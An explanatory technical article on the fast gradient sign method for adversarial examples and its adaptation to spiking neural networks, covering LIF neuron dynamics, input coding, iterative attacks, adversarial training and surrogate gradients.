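# The Fast Gradient Sign Method and Its Adaptation to Spiking Neural Networks

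## Adversarial examples and spiking networks: the basics

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes an input very slightly to make a neural network misclassify it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the method for image classifiers. FGSM shifts every pixel by the same small amount, up or down, in whichever direction increases the classifier's error, and finds these directions with a single backward pass through the network. Researchers now routinely use it, alongside stronger iterative attacks, to test how a classifier behaves under deliberate interference.

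A spiking neural network (SNN) is a network whose units exchange all-or-nothing pulses, or spikes, over a series of time steps. A conventional artificial neural network (ANN) instead passes continuous values from input to output once. SNNs attract interest largely because they can save energy. *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning* (Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues, 2021) explains that when a spike has a value of 1, the hardware can simply read the weight instead of multiplying it by an activation. Most units are also silent most of the time, so specialised neuromorphic chips can skip much of the work. Intended uses include drones and medical implants. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that SNNs trained with the usual gradient methods are vulnerable to the same small adversarial changes as ANNs.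 FGSM must be adapted to measure this vulnerability, because it was designed for networks without spikes or time steps.

### Adversarial examples and the input gradient

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier assigns it the wrong class, although a person would still recognise the right one. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) dates early attacks of this kind to 1988 and cites 2004 work demonstrating adversarial examples for spam filters. In 2013, two groups independently found that gradient-based optimisation produces such inputs for neural networks. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the output of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, without altering any pixel by more than the smallest step of an 8-bit image encoding.

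To find such an input, the attacker needs a measure of how wrong the classifier is. This measure is the loss L(W, x, y), a number that depends on the weights W, the input x and the correct label y. For classification, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

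Training and attack can both use this loss. Training holds the data fixed, computes the weight gradient ∂L/∂W, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The attacker instead holds the weights fixed and computes the input gradient ∂L/∂x, which has one entry for each input value, or 3,072 entries for a 32 × 32 colour image from the common CIFAR-10 benchmark. A positive entry means that slightly increasing that input value increases the loss, and FGSM uses only the sign of each entry.

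Without some limit the attacker could simply replace the picture. The usual limit is a perturbation budget, ε, on the maximum norm of the change. If δ is the difference between the altered and the original input, the rule is

‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ| ≤ ε

so no single value may move by more than ε, while all of them may move at once. With pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 allows each colour value to change by 8 of its 255 grey levels. Sharmin, Rathi and colleagues (2020), in *Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, use exactly this budget and describe it as the upper end of normal practice. Other data can justify other limits: Goodfellow and colleagues allowed 0.25 on the handwritten digits of MNIST, arguing that each pixel there encodes little more than ink or no ink. An accuracy under attack therefore means little until one knows ε and the dataset.

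An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only when it outputs a class the attacker chose beforehand. Nearly all SNN studies test untargeted attacks.

The attacker's knowledge matters at least as much. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target network, including its weights, and can compute its input gradient directly. In a black-box attack, as NIST uses the term, the attacker knows little or nothing about the network and can at most query it and read its outputs. A transfer attack also avoids using the target's gradient. The attacker computes adversarial examples on a substitute network and tries them on the target, which often works because different networks tend to make the same mistakes. In an MNIST experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, transfer was a real threat but much weaker than white-box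 access. Examples computed on one network gave a second network an error rate of 40.9%, while a network of the same kind as the second had an error rate of 89.4% on examples computed from its own gradient.

SNN papers often use "black-box" to mean a transfer attack. Sharmin and colleagues take their black-box examples from a separately trained ANN with the same layout as the target, whereas *MPD-SGR* (2025), a paper on a defence for SNNs, uses a substitute SNN. A substitute SNN is presumably closer to the target than an ANN is, so the two papers' results are not directly comparable.

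### A spiking neuron, step by step

The standard unit of an SNN is the leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron. Its origin lies in experiments of 1907, in which Louis Lapicque stimulated the nerve of a frog's leg and concluded that a neuron roughly resembles a circuit with a resistor and a capacitor. Incoming current charges the circuit, and the charge leaks away between inputs. Software models use a version in discrete time, with two rules for every step t:

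u[t] = λ · u[t−1] + I[t]

s[t] = 1 if u[t] ≥ θ, otherwise 0

Here u is the membrane potential, the neuron's running sum of its inputs. I[t] is the weighted input, the sum of each incoming value times the weight of its connection. The neuron emits a spike, s[t] = 1, when the potential reaches the threshold θ. The leak factor λ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the old potential kept at each step. With λ = 0.9 and no spike in between, an input from ten steps ago still contributes about 35% of its original value. Setting λ = 1 removes the leak and gives the integrate-and-fire (IF) neuron. Some papers write λ as β or τ.

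A spike resets the potential. Under a hard reset it drops to zero. Under a soft reset it drops by θ, and any excess above the threshold stays in the sum. Writing the resets into the update gives

hard reset: u[t] = λ · u[t−1] · (1 − s[t−1]) + I[t]

soft reset: u[t] = λ · (u[t−1] − θ · s[t−1]) + I[t]

*Advancing Training Efficiency of Deep Spiking Neural Networks through Rate-based Backpropagation* (2024) uses the soft version. Some authors instead subtract the full threshold after the leak, which is equivalent when λ = 1.

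The table shows the difference for θ = 1, a constant weighted input of 0.4 and a starting potential of zero. It lists the potential before any reset, with spikes in bold.

| Neuron | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, soft reset | 0.40 | 0.80 | **1.20** | 0.60 | **1.00** | 0.40 | 0.80 | **1.20** | 0.60 | **1.00** | 0.4 |
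| λ = 1, hard reset | 0.40 | 0.80 | **1.20** | 0.40 | 0.80 | **1.20** | 0.40 | 0.80 | **1.20** | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| λ = 0.9, soft reset | 0.40 | 0.76 | **1.08** | 0.48 | 0.83 | **1.15** | 0.53 | 0.88 | **1.19** | 0.57 | 0.3 |

The firing rate is the number of spikes divided by T, the number of time steps. With no leak and a soft reset, the rate equals the input, 0.4. A hard reset discards the excess of 0.2 at every spike, which lowers the rate to 0.3.

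Researchers have not settled whether a soft or hard reset gives better accuracy. Eshraghian and colleagues report better results with a soft reset, and *Spiking Neural Networks Incrementally Track Firing-Rate Networks* (2026) adopts it for accuracy and ease of analysis. In the experiments of *Training Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2020), however, soft reset did better only in networks of a few layers, and hard reset did better in deep ones. This may be because a hard reset erases the potential's history and, with it, the errors that approximate gradients accumulate, but the paper offers this only as a guess. An attacker has to differentiate through whichever reset the target SNN uses.

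In a full network, each layer's spikes are the input to the next layer, and every neuron updates once per time step. The network must then turn T steps of output into one decision. One common method is to count each output neuron's spikes and pick the class whose neuron has the highest firing rate. Another is to add up each output neuron's membrane potential over all steps, often using output neurons that never spike. In either case, the totals can replace an ANN's class scores in the same cross-entropy loss. A rarer method picks the class whose neuron fires first.

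### Getting images and events into the network

A still image has no time dimension, so the designer of a spiking network has to supply one. Direct coding does this by feeding the network the same real-valued image at every time step. The first layer computes weighted sums of the pixel values, and its neurons produce the first spikes. This encoding is deterministic and loses no image information before the first layer's weights are applied.

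Poisson coding turns the image itself into spikes. In *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), the encoder draws a separate random number for each pixel at every step, uniformly between 0 and 1, and emits a spike if the pixel's brightness exceeds it. The probability of a spike therefore equals the brightness. (Sharmin and colleagues describe the draw as coming from a normal distribution with mean 0, but a black pixel would then fire half the time, so they almost certainly meant a uniform draw.) A pixel of brightness 0.7 yields on average 7 spikes in 10 steps, but the observed rate varies around 0.7 with a standard deviation of about 0.14, which falls to about 0.05 at 100 steps. A short run thus gives the network a noisy picture that differs each time.

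Kim, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Rate Coding or Direct Coding*, compared direct coding with Poisson coding, which they call rate coding, under equal conditions on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Direct coding was generally more accurate, especially with few time steps, and its advantage grew with deeper networks and harder datasets. They attributed this to the first layer, whose weights can learn a good conversion into spikes. On a simulated accelerator chip, their CIFAR-10 network used about a third less energy per image with Poisson coding, because the first layer received single bits.

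An event camera, or dynamic vision sensor (DVS), has pixels that work independently and record only changes in brightness, with microsecond resolution. Each event consists of a time, two coordinates and a polarity, which shows whether the pixel became brighter or darker. The DVS Gesture dataset contains recordings of 11 hand gestures under three lighting conditions. To feed a recording to an SNN, researchers usually divide it into time intervals and count the events at each pixel in each interval. This produces a series of frames that, unlike a repeated image, differ from step to step. Each frame has whole-number values and one channel per polarity. Many neuromorphic chips accept only single bits, so researchers reduce every count to 0 or 1 for these chips.

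### Conversion and direct training

There are two ways to obtain a working SNN. The first, conversion, starts from an ANN trained in the ordinary way and reinterprets its activations as firing rates. This can work because an IF neuron with soft reset reproduces a positive input as a rate, up to the limit of one spike per step (first row of the table above). Sharmin and colleagues keep the weights and change only the thresholds. They run training images through the network as Poisson spikes, record the largest weighted input that reaches the first layer, set that layer's threshold to this value, and go on to the next layer. The method suits only neurons without leak. It also needs long runs, since rates are fine-grained only when T is large, and their converted networks used 2,500 time steps.

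Direct training unrolls the SNN over time and applies backpropagation, using a smooth substitute for the derivative of the spike (a surrogate gradient). Every time step uses the same weights, so the weight gradient sums the contributions from all steps. Sharmin and colleagues converted an ANN to an SNN, then trained it further by backpropagation, and needed only 100 to 200 time steps. In 2021, Eshraghian and colleagues still ranked conversion first for accuracy on static images. By 2025, *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* described directly trained SNNs as comparable to ANNs in accuracy. Most of the recent work on attacks concerns directly trained SNNs.

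### Two obstacles for the attack

FGSM requires an input gradient, and the spike rule does not supply a usable one. In the table, the neuron with hard reset and no leak spikes at every third step for any constant input from 1/3 up to just below 1/2, so a small change of the input within that range does not change the output. At 1/2 the pattern jumps to a spike at every second step. The derivative of a spike with respect to the membrane potential is therefore zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is infinite. Backpropagation multiplies these derivatives layer by layer, and a factor of zero makes the gradient zero before it reaches the pixels.

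A small change can still push a neuron over the threshold even where the derivative is zero, so the network is not safe from attack. Wang and colleagues model this by adding normally distributed noise to the membrane potential. A neuron two standard deviations below the threshold then has about a 2% chance of switching from silence to a spike, and the chance approaches 50% as the potential nears the threshold. An attacker wants to know which pixels would push those nearby neurons over the threshold, but the exact derivative does not provide this information. Poisson coding adds another hard comparison before the network, between each pixel and a random number.

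The other obstacle is that a spiking network runs over several time steps. Under direct coding, each pixel value enters the network at all T steps. The charge it adds to first-layer neurons at one step partly remains at later steps, and any spikes it helps cause go on to deeper layers. The loss depends on the output of all steps together, so each pixel value affects it along many paths. Backpropagating through the steps gives a separate derivative for every pixel value at every step, or 30,720 derivatives for a CIFAR-10 image with T = 10. However, the attacker can alter the image only once, by 3,072 shifts, and the derivatives for one pixel value can have opposite signs. The original method has no rule for combining them. With event frames, each value belongs to a single step, so this conflict does not arise. But if the frames are binary, a shift of 8/255 turns a 0 or a 1 into a value that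 no such frame can contain.

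## How the sign of the gradient becomes a perturbation

Neither obstacle arises in a conventional network, where FGSM follows from a short calculation. The spiking version keeps the same final step and changes only the gradient used in it.

### The derivation

Let g be the input gradient ∂L/∂x at the original input x, with entries g₁ to gₙ. For a small change δ, the loss is approximately a linear function of that change:

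L(W, x + δ, y) ≈ L(W, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker cannot influence L(W, x, y), so the task is to make the sum as large as possible while keeping every |δᵢ| at or below ε. Because the maximum norm limits each entry separately, the attacker can maximise the terms one by one. If gᵢ is positive, gᵢδᵢ is largest at δᵢ = +ε, and if gᵢ is negative, it is largest at δᵢ = −ε. Either way the term equals ε|gᵢ|. All entries together give

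δ = ε · sign(g)

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|), or ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Goodfellow and colleagues derived the rule in this way.

The sign comes from limiting δ by the maximum norm, not from anything specific to neural networks. If the attacker instead limits the Euclidean length of δ, the best change points along the gradient itself, δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂. Tanay and Griffin (2016) prefer this version in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objecting that the maximum norm assigns the same size to a change in one corner pixel as to a change across the whole picture, which a person would not do.

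Suppose an attacker wants to raise a linear score with weights w = (0.5, −0.2, 0.1), using ε = 0.1. The gradient of the score is w, so the shift is ε sign(w) = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), and the score rises by 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.08. A shift proportional to the weights, scaled so that its largest entry is also 0.1, would be (0.1, −0.04, 0.02) and would raise the score by only 0.06.

An image has many more inputs. With 3,072 inputs, a mean absolute weight of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the score changes by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96, although each input contributes only about 0.0003. If the score is the difference between two class scores, a change of 0.96 multiplies the odds between those classes by about 2.6. Random noise of the same size per pixel changes the score far less because its contributions mostly cancel. If every weight has a magnitude of exactly 0.01 and the signs of the shifts are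 random, the score typically changes by about 0.017, 55 times less.

### What the sign keeps and what it discards

The sign keeps the direction in which each input value should move and discards how much the loss depends on that value. A pixel with a derivative of 0.000001 moves as far as a pixel with a derivative of 1. In the linear approximation this does no harm, since every shift in the right direction increases the loss. In a real network, the smallest derivatives are most likely to change sign before the pixel has moved by the full ε. Multiplying the whole gradient by a positive constant does not change the perturbation.

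The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM leaves a pixel with no gradient unchanged. If the entire gradient is zero, FGSM returns the original image, and an evaluation then counts that image as having survived the attack even though it was never perturbed. Conventional networks can come close to this when they are very confident. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, points out that the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks exponentially as the correct class's score rises above the others, and computer arithmetic eventually rounds such a gradient to zero. In an SNN with the exact spike derivative, the gradient would be zero for nearly every image.

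The perturbed image must also remain a valid image. With pixels between 0 and 1, the attacker clips the result:

x_adv = min(1, max(0, x + ε · sign(g)))

The clipped image still solves the linearised problem when the constraint includes the pixel range, because each value moves as far as it can in the direction that helps the attacker. However, clipping reduces the gain, since a black pixel that the attacker wants to darken contributes nothing. This matters most for MNIST, whose digits are nearly black and white.

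For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces the correct label with the desired one and reverses the sign:

x_adv = x − ε · sign(∂L(W, x, y_target)/∂x)

This lowers the loss for the target class and so raises the probability that the network assigns to it. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used this formula with the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. They wanted targets because ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes, includes several breeds of sled dog, and an untargeted attack may only make the network confuse one breed with another.

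### The results of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the attack on three undefended classifiers. A softmax classifier, which computes one linear score per class and turns the scores into probabilities, misclassified 99.9% of the perturbed MNIST digits at ε = 0.25 and assigned an average probability of 79.3% to its wrong answers. A maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, had a lower error rate of 89.4%, but its average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15% at ε = 0.1, with an average confidence of 96.6% in its wrong answers.

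These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. A perturbation with ε = 0.25 is plainly visible on MNIST images. The CIFAR-10 figure is hard to compare with later work because ε = 0.1 was applied to preprocessed images with a standard deviation of about 0.5, rather than to pixels scaled from 0 to 1.

FGSM involves no approximation when the classifier is logistic regression. This model separates two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, by the margin m = y(w·x + b), which is positive when the classification is correct. Its loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), always falls as m rises, so the perturbation that most increases the loss is the one that most reduces the margin. Because the margin is linear in x, FGSM finds this perturbation exactly and lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, the most the budget allows. On the task of telling handwritten 3s from 7s, the attack raised the error rate of Goodfellow and colleagues'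 model from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

With more than two classes, the attack is no longer exact, even if every class score is linear, because one perturbation usually cannot align with the weights of all classes at once. In a deep network, the scores are nonlinear in the input, so the linear calculation holds only near the original image.

### Does linearity cause adversarial examples?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued from the attack's success that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Researchers had previously suspected that the networks' extreme nonlinearity was the cause. If n weights have a mean magnitude of m, a perturbation of size ε can shift a linear score by εmn, so the shift grows with the number of inputs even though the change to each pixel stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues also observed that designers build networks from nearly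 linear parts because these are easier to train. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), for instance, outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" supports its linear explanation partly by following a digit image along the FGSM direction. The class scores changed along nearly straight lines, and the image stayed misclassified over a wide, unbroken range of ε. The paper also compares mistakes across models. When a maxout network and a softmax classifier both misclassified an example made for the maxout network, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The maxout network's agreement with a radial basis function network, which responds only near stored points and is far less linear, was 54.3%.

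Tanay and Griffin disputed the argument about dimension. They wrote that the clean score w·x is also a sum of n terms, so it should grow along with the perturbation's effect and leave the ratio of the two unchanged. To test this, they enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which gave about fifty times as many inputs, and trained a linear support vector machine on each version. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. The perturbation needed to fool them on 99% of test digits had a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. That is a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the extra inputs had not made the classifier easier to fool.

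*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that the sum of the absolute gradient entries grows as the square root of the input dimension n. The proof covers many standard architectures, but only before training. This sum is exactly the predicted gain from FGSM per unit of ε. The result differs from the one for the enlarged digits, but the two are compatible given how the weights and data scale. Networks usually start with random weights whose size shrinks as 1/√n, which keeps the clean score at about the same size for any n. An attacker who aligns all the signs still gains n × 1/√n = √n. In the enlarged digits, neighbouring pixels repeat the same information, so the clean signal grows as fast as the attack. More inputs therefore help the attacker in some settings but not in others.

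Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem without adversarial examples. Each image has a left half of random noise and a right half that is either all black or all white, and the classifier learns to ignore the noise. Following its gradient turns a black half grey and then white, at which point a person would change the label too. Linearity alone is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples. They argue that adversarial examples arise where the class boundary runs very close to the region of input space that real images occupy. Such a boundary can separate the training images well and still be a short step away from each of them.

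Sotoudeh and Thakur tested linearity most directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019). A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so any straight line through its input space divides into segments on which the network is exactly linear. They developed an algorithm to find all these segments and applied it to the line between an image and its FGSM counterpart. They found many segments, whereas there would be only one if the image and the adversarial example lay in the same linear region. The FGSM lines also tended to have more segments per unit of length than lines in random directions. In one comparison on normally trained networks, the median ratio was 1.36, although a quarter of the lines had a ratio of 0.99 or less.

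Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledged that the explanation does not need strict linearity, because many segments with nearly the same slope would behave like one. They therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line and found an average error of more than 250%. They also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer segments than ordinary ones, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that networks are too linear.

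These measurements count heavily against the explanation in its literal form, but they do not imply that FGSM should fail. The actual rise in the loss is the slope in the direction of δ, averaged over the whole path:

L(x + δ) − L(x) = ∫₀¹ g(x + tδ) · δ dt

The loss rises whenever this average is positive, even if the gradient changes in length and many of its entries reverse sign. If the gradient grew to three and a half times its original length without changing direction, its error would be 250% and the attack would be stronger than predicted. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly wrote that the direction needs only a positive dot product with the gradient and a large enough ε.

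In the example with 3,072 inputs, if all weights have the same magnitude and only 60% of the signs are right, the wrong signs cancel two thirds of the gain from the right ones. The score still moves by 0.2 × 0.96, or about 0.19, which is eleven times the typical effect of random noise. An approximate gradient with mostly correct signs can therefore be enough for the attack to work, which is why the method is usable on spiking networks.

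### Repeating the step

Since the gradient changes along the way, an attacker can take a smaller step, compute the gradient again and continue from there. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, called this the basic iterative method:

x⁰ = x

xᵏ⁺¹ = clip(xᵏ + α · sign(∂L/∂x at xᵏ))

Here α is the step size, and the clip function keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and within the valid pixel range. The step size was one grey level out of 255, and the number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, with ε in grey levels. For ε = 8 that gives 10 steps, enough for a pixel to change by the full 8 levels and then move back.

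Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established the standard version, in which the attacker starts from a random point within the budget instead of from the original image. This can help if the gradient at the original image is uninformative. The projection moves any input outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it, and for the maximum norm this is the same clipping of each value. The attacker may also restart from several random points and keep the most damaging result.

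An example with a single input value shows how repeated steps can raise the loss more than one step does. Suppose that shifting the input by δ changes the loss by δ − 8δ², and that the budget is ε = 0.1. The slope at δ = 0 is positive, so FGSM moves to 0.1, where the loss has risen by 0.02. The peak is at 0.0625, where the rise is about 0.031. An iterative attack with steps of α = 0.02 reaches 0.08, where the slope is negative, and then alternates between 0.06 and 0.08, where the rise is about 0.03. It gets closer to the peak because it can end anywhere within the budget, while FGSM always moves the full distance ε.

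The ImageNet experiments in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* show the same effect in a large network. The table gives the accuracy of an undefended Inception v3 classifier, with ε in grey levels. The classifier's accuracy on clean images was about 78%. "Least likely" marks attacks that target the class the network ranked last.

| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
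| One step, least likely | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Basic iterative, untargeted | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Iterative, least likely | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

The one-step attack did slightly worse at ε = 16 than at ε = 8, even though ε = 16 also permits every image within 8 grey levels of the original. Its single step had overshot better adversarial examples closer to the original. Repeating the targeted step nearly eliminated correct answers, but the untargeted iterative attack improved only slowly as ε grew. An attack's strength therefore depends on the loss it follows as well as the number of steps.

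For a network trained to withstand PGD, the gap between one-step and multi-step attacks is smaller but still substantial. Mądry and colleagues reported 87.3% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images for such a network. At ε = 8/255, accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Testing with FGSM alone would therefore have overstated the network's robustness by about ten percentage points. Some other networks resist FGSM almost completely but fail against PGD. On an undefended MNIST network, further steps could reduce accuracy little more, since FGSM alone lowered it from 99.2% to 6.4% at ε = 0.3.

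Mądry and colleagues explained that one step is likely to be enough when ε is small, because the loss is then often close to linear around the image and FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD. As ε grows, the successful perturbations become less related to the original gradient. Some had a negative dot product with it, so FGSM could not have found them. To check whether PGD was missing examples with a much higher loss, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, though they could not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss.

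Iterative attacks take more computation than FGSM. FGSM needs one gradient per image, 20-step PGD needs 20, and the strongest PGD test that Mądry and colleagues ran on MNIST, with 100 steps and 20 restarts, needs 2,000. For an SNN, each gradient requires a pass through all T time steps. The extra steps can also make adversarial examples transfer less well to other networks, as Kurakin and colleagues found when they compared iterative and one-step examples on ImageNet.

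### How researchers use FGSM now

For conventional networks, much of the current work on FGSM concerns defence. Adversarial training generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues already did this in 2014 by giving equal weight to the loss on clean and on perturbed images, which reduced the maxout network's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later stated the general goal as a problem with two levels:

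minimise over W the average of max L(W, x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the adversarial examples it produces. Solving the inner problem with PGD multiplies the computation needed for every training step, so fast adversarial training uses a single FGSM-like attack step instead.

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared over twenty methods of this kind under equal conditions, measuring robustness with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks that needs no tuning. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training took 1,996 seconds and achieved 37.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. PGD training took 6,954 seconds and reached 44.3%, or 50.5% with weight averaging, which smooths the weights over the course of training. The averaged PGD result is the fair comparison for the single-step methods, since they also used weight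 averaging. The best of them came close to it in much less time. One, LIET, reached 50.0% in 2,605 seconds, and on the harder Tiny-ImageNet dataset it scored 19.9%, compared with 19.8% for PGD with weight averaging.

Many of the improved methods start from a random or previously learned perturbation, and *SORA* (2026) describes others that adapt the step size to each image. Most aim to prevent catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the one-step attack but suddenly loses its robustness to PGD. In one such collapse, Pan found that the cosine between the one-step direction and the PGD direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00 within 100 training batches. The two directions had become unrelated, so the linear calculation no longer pointed towards the damaging inputs.

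Researchers in this area have largely stopped using FGSM for final evaluation. Pan and Yao train most of their networks with some form of the one-step attack, but they evaluate all of them with PGD of 10, 20 and 50 steps, AutoAttack and another strong attack.

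## Obtaining a gradient through a spike

FGSM needs an input gradient whose signs are mostly correct, but exact differentiation of a spiking network does not provide one. The derivative of a spike with respect to the membrane potential, ∂s/∂u, is zero everywhere except at the threshold, and computed potentials almost never exactly equal it. Every path from a pixel to the loss passes through at least one spike, so plain backpropagation returns zero for every pixel.

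### Surrogate gradients

Researchers who train SNNs directly face the same zero and avoid it with a surrogate gradient. The forward pass keeps the hard threshold, so the network's spikes and predictions stay the same. In the backward pass, a substitute function φ(u) replaces ∂s/∂u. Four common choices are:

rectangular: φ(u) = 1/(2a) if |u − θ| < a, otherwise 0

triangular: φ(u) = max(0, γ − |u − θ|) / γ²

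arctangent: φ(u) = k / (2 · (1 + (πk(u − θ)/2)²))

Gaussian: φ(u) = exp(−(u − θ)² / (2σ²)) / (σ√(2π))

Larger values of a, γ and σ widen the curve, while a larger k narrows it. The area under each curve is 1 because the curve is the derivative of a function that rises gradually from 0 to 1 around the threshold, where the real spike function jumps.

The Gaussian is the derivative, with respect to u, of a neuron's chance of spiking when normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ disturbs the potential.

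A surrogate can depend on the time since the neuron last spiked instead of on its potential. Sharmin and colleagues tried one such surrogate, 0.3 · exp(−0.01 · Δt), where Δt is the number of time steps since the last spike. They also tried a linear function of the potential, and the two gave similar training results.

### Two paths backwards

Backpropagation through time (BPTT) applies the chain rule to the network unrolled over its time steps. Let eˡ[t] be the derivative of the loss with respect to the membrane potentials of layer l at step t. For neurons with a hard reset, the recursion is

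∂L/∂sˡ[t] = (Wˡ⁺¹)ᵀ eˡ⁺¹[t] − λ · uˡ[t] · eˡ[t+1]

eˡ[t] = φ(uˡ[t]) · ∂L/∂sˡ[t] + λ · (1 − sˡ[t]) · eˡ[t+1]

The computation starts at the output layer and the last time step, beyond which e is zero, and works backward to the first layer and the first time step.

Errors travel back through the layers and through the membrane potential. A spike feeds the next layer at the same time step, so that layer's errors return through the weights Wˡ⁺¹, and φ then carries them across the spike. The neuron also keeps a fraction λ of its potential for the next step, so the same fraction of that step's error comes back, unless a spike has erased the potential in between. The term with −λ · uˡ[t] accounts for this erasure, because a spike removes potential that the neuron would otherwise carry forward. With a soft reset, θ replaces uˡ[t] in this term and the factor (1 − sˡ[t]) disappears.

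Suppose a pixel with a value of 0.8 reaches a neuron with θ = 1 through a weight of 0.5, so that the weighted input is 0.4 at each of three steps. With λ = 0.9, the potentials are 0.40, 0.76 and 1.08, and the neuron spikes at the third step. Suppose also that every spike lowers the loss by 1. A triangular surrogate with γ = 1 has the values 0.40, 0.76 and 0.92 at these potentials, and the recursion runs as follows:

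e[3] = 0.92 · (−1) = −0.92

e[2] = 0.76 · (−1 + 0.63) − 0.82 = −1.11

e[1] = 0.40 · (−1 + 0.40) − 1.00 = −1.24

Multiplying by the weight of 0.5 gives input derivatives of −0.62, −0.55 and −0.46 for the three steps. The first is the largest in magnitude because charge that arrives early still affects the later steps. All three are negative, so FGSM darkens the pixel. This is the correct direction, because a drop of about 0.062, or 16/255, keeps the third potential below the threshold and removes the spike. The exact derivative is zero at all three steps.

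For FGSM, the shape of the surrogate matters more than its height. In a plain stack of layers without the reset term, every path from a pixel to the loss crosses exactly one spike per layer, so doubling φ everywhere multiplies the whole input gradient by the same positive number without changing its signs. The reset term and shortcut connections create paths that cross different numbers of spikes, so with them, doubling φ can change the signs.

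### Too narrow and too wide

A narrow surrogate gradient is zero for most neurons, while a wide one is nonzero even for neurons whose spiking no permitted perturbation could change. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* calls the first problem gradient vanishing and the second gradient mismatch.

In an invented example, one pixel feeds five neurons with potentials of −0.5, 0.2, 0.7, 0.97 and 1.4 and a threshold of 1. The pixel's weight is +1 for the neuron at 0.97 and −0.5 for each of the others, and a spike in any neuron adds the same amount to the loss. If the attacker raises the pixel by 8/255, or about 0.031, the neuron at 0.97 reaches 1.001 and spikes, while the other four behave as before. Lowering the pixel by the same amount changes no neuron's output. The gradient for this pixel should therefore be positive.

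| Surrogate | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.97 | 1.4 | Pixel gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangular, a = 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rectangular, a = 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Triangular, γ = 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.60 | +0.22 |
| Arctangent, k = 2 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.39 | +0.44 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.58 | +0.06 |

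The narrow rectangle gives a zero gradient even for the neuron at 0.97, so FGSM would leave the pixel unchanged. The wide rectangle weights all five neurons equally, so the four that cannot switch outweigh the one that can, and FGSM would move the pixel the wrong way. The remaining curves give the right sign because they give more weight to neurons near the threshold. Wang and colleagues find that these neurons set the upper limit on an attack's potential strength.

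A path through the network contributes to the gradient only if φ is nonzero at every neuron along it, so the fraction of paths that contribute shrinks with depth. If a random fifth of the neurons in each layer lie inside the window where φ is nonzero, only one path in 3,125 contributes across five layers.

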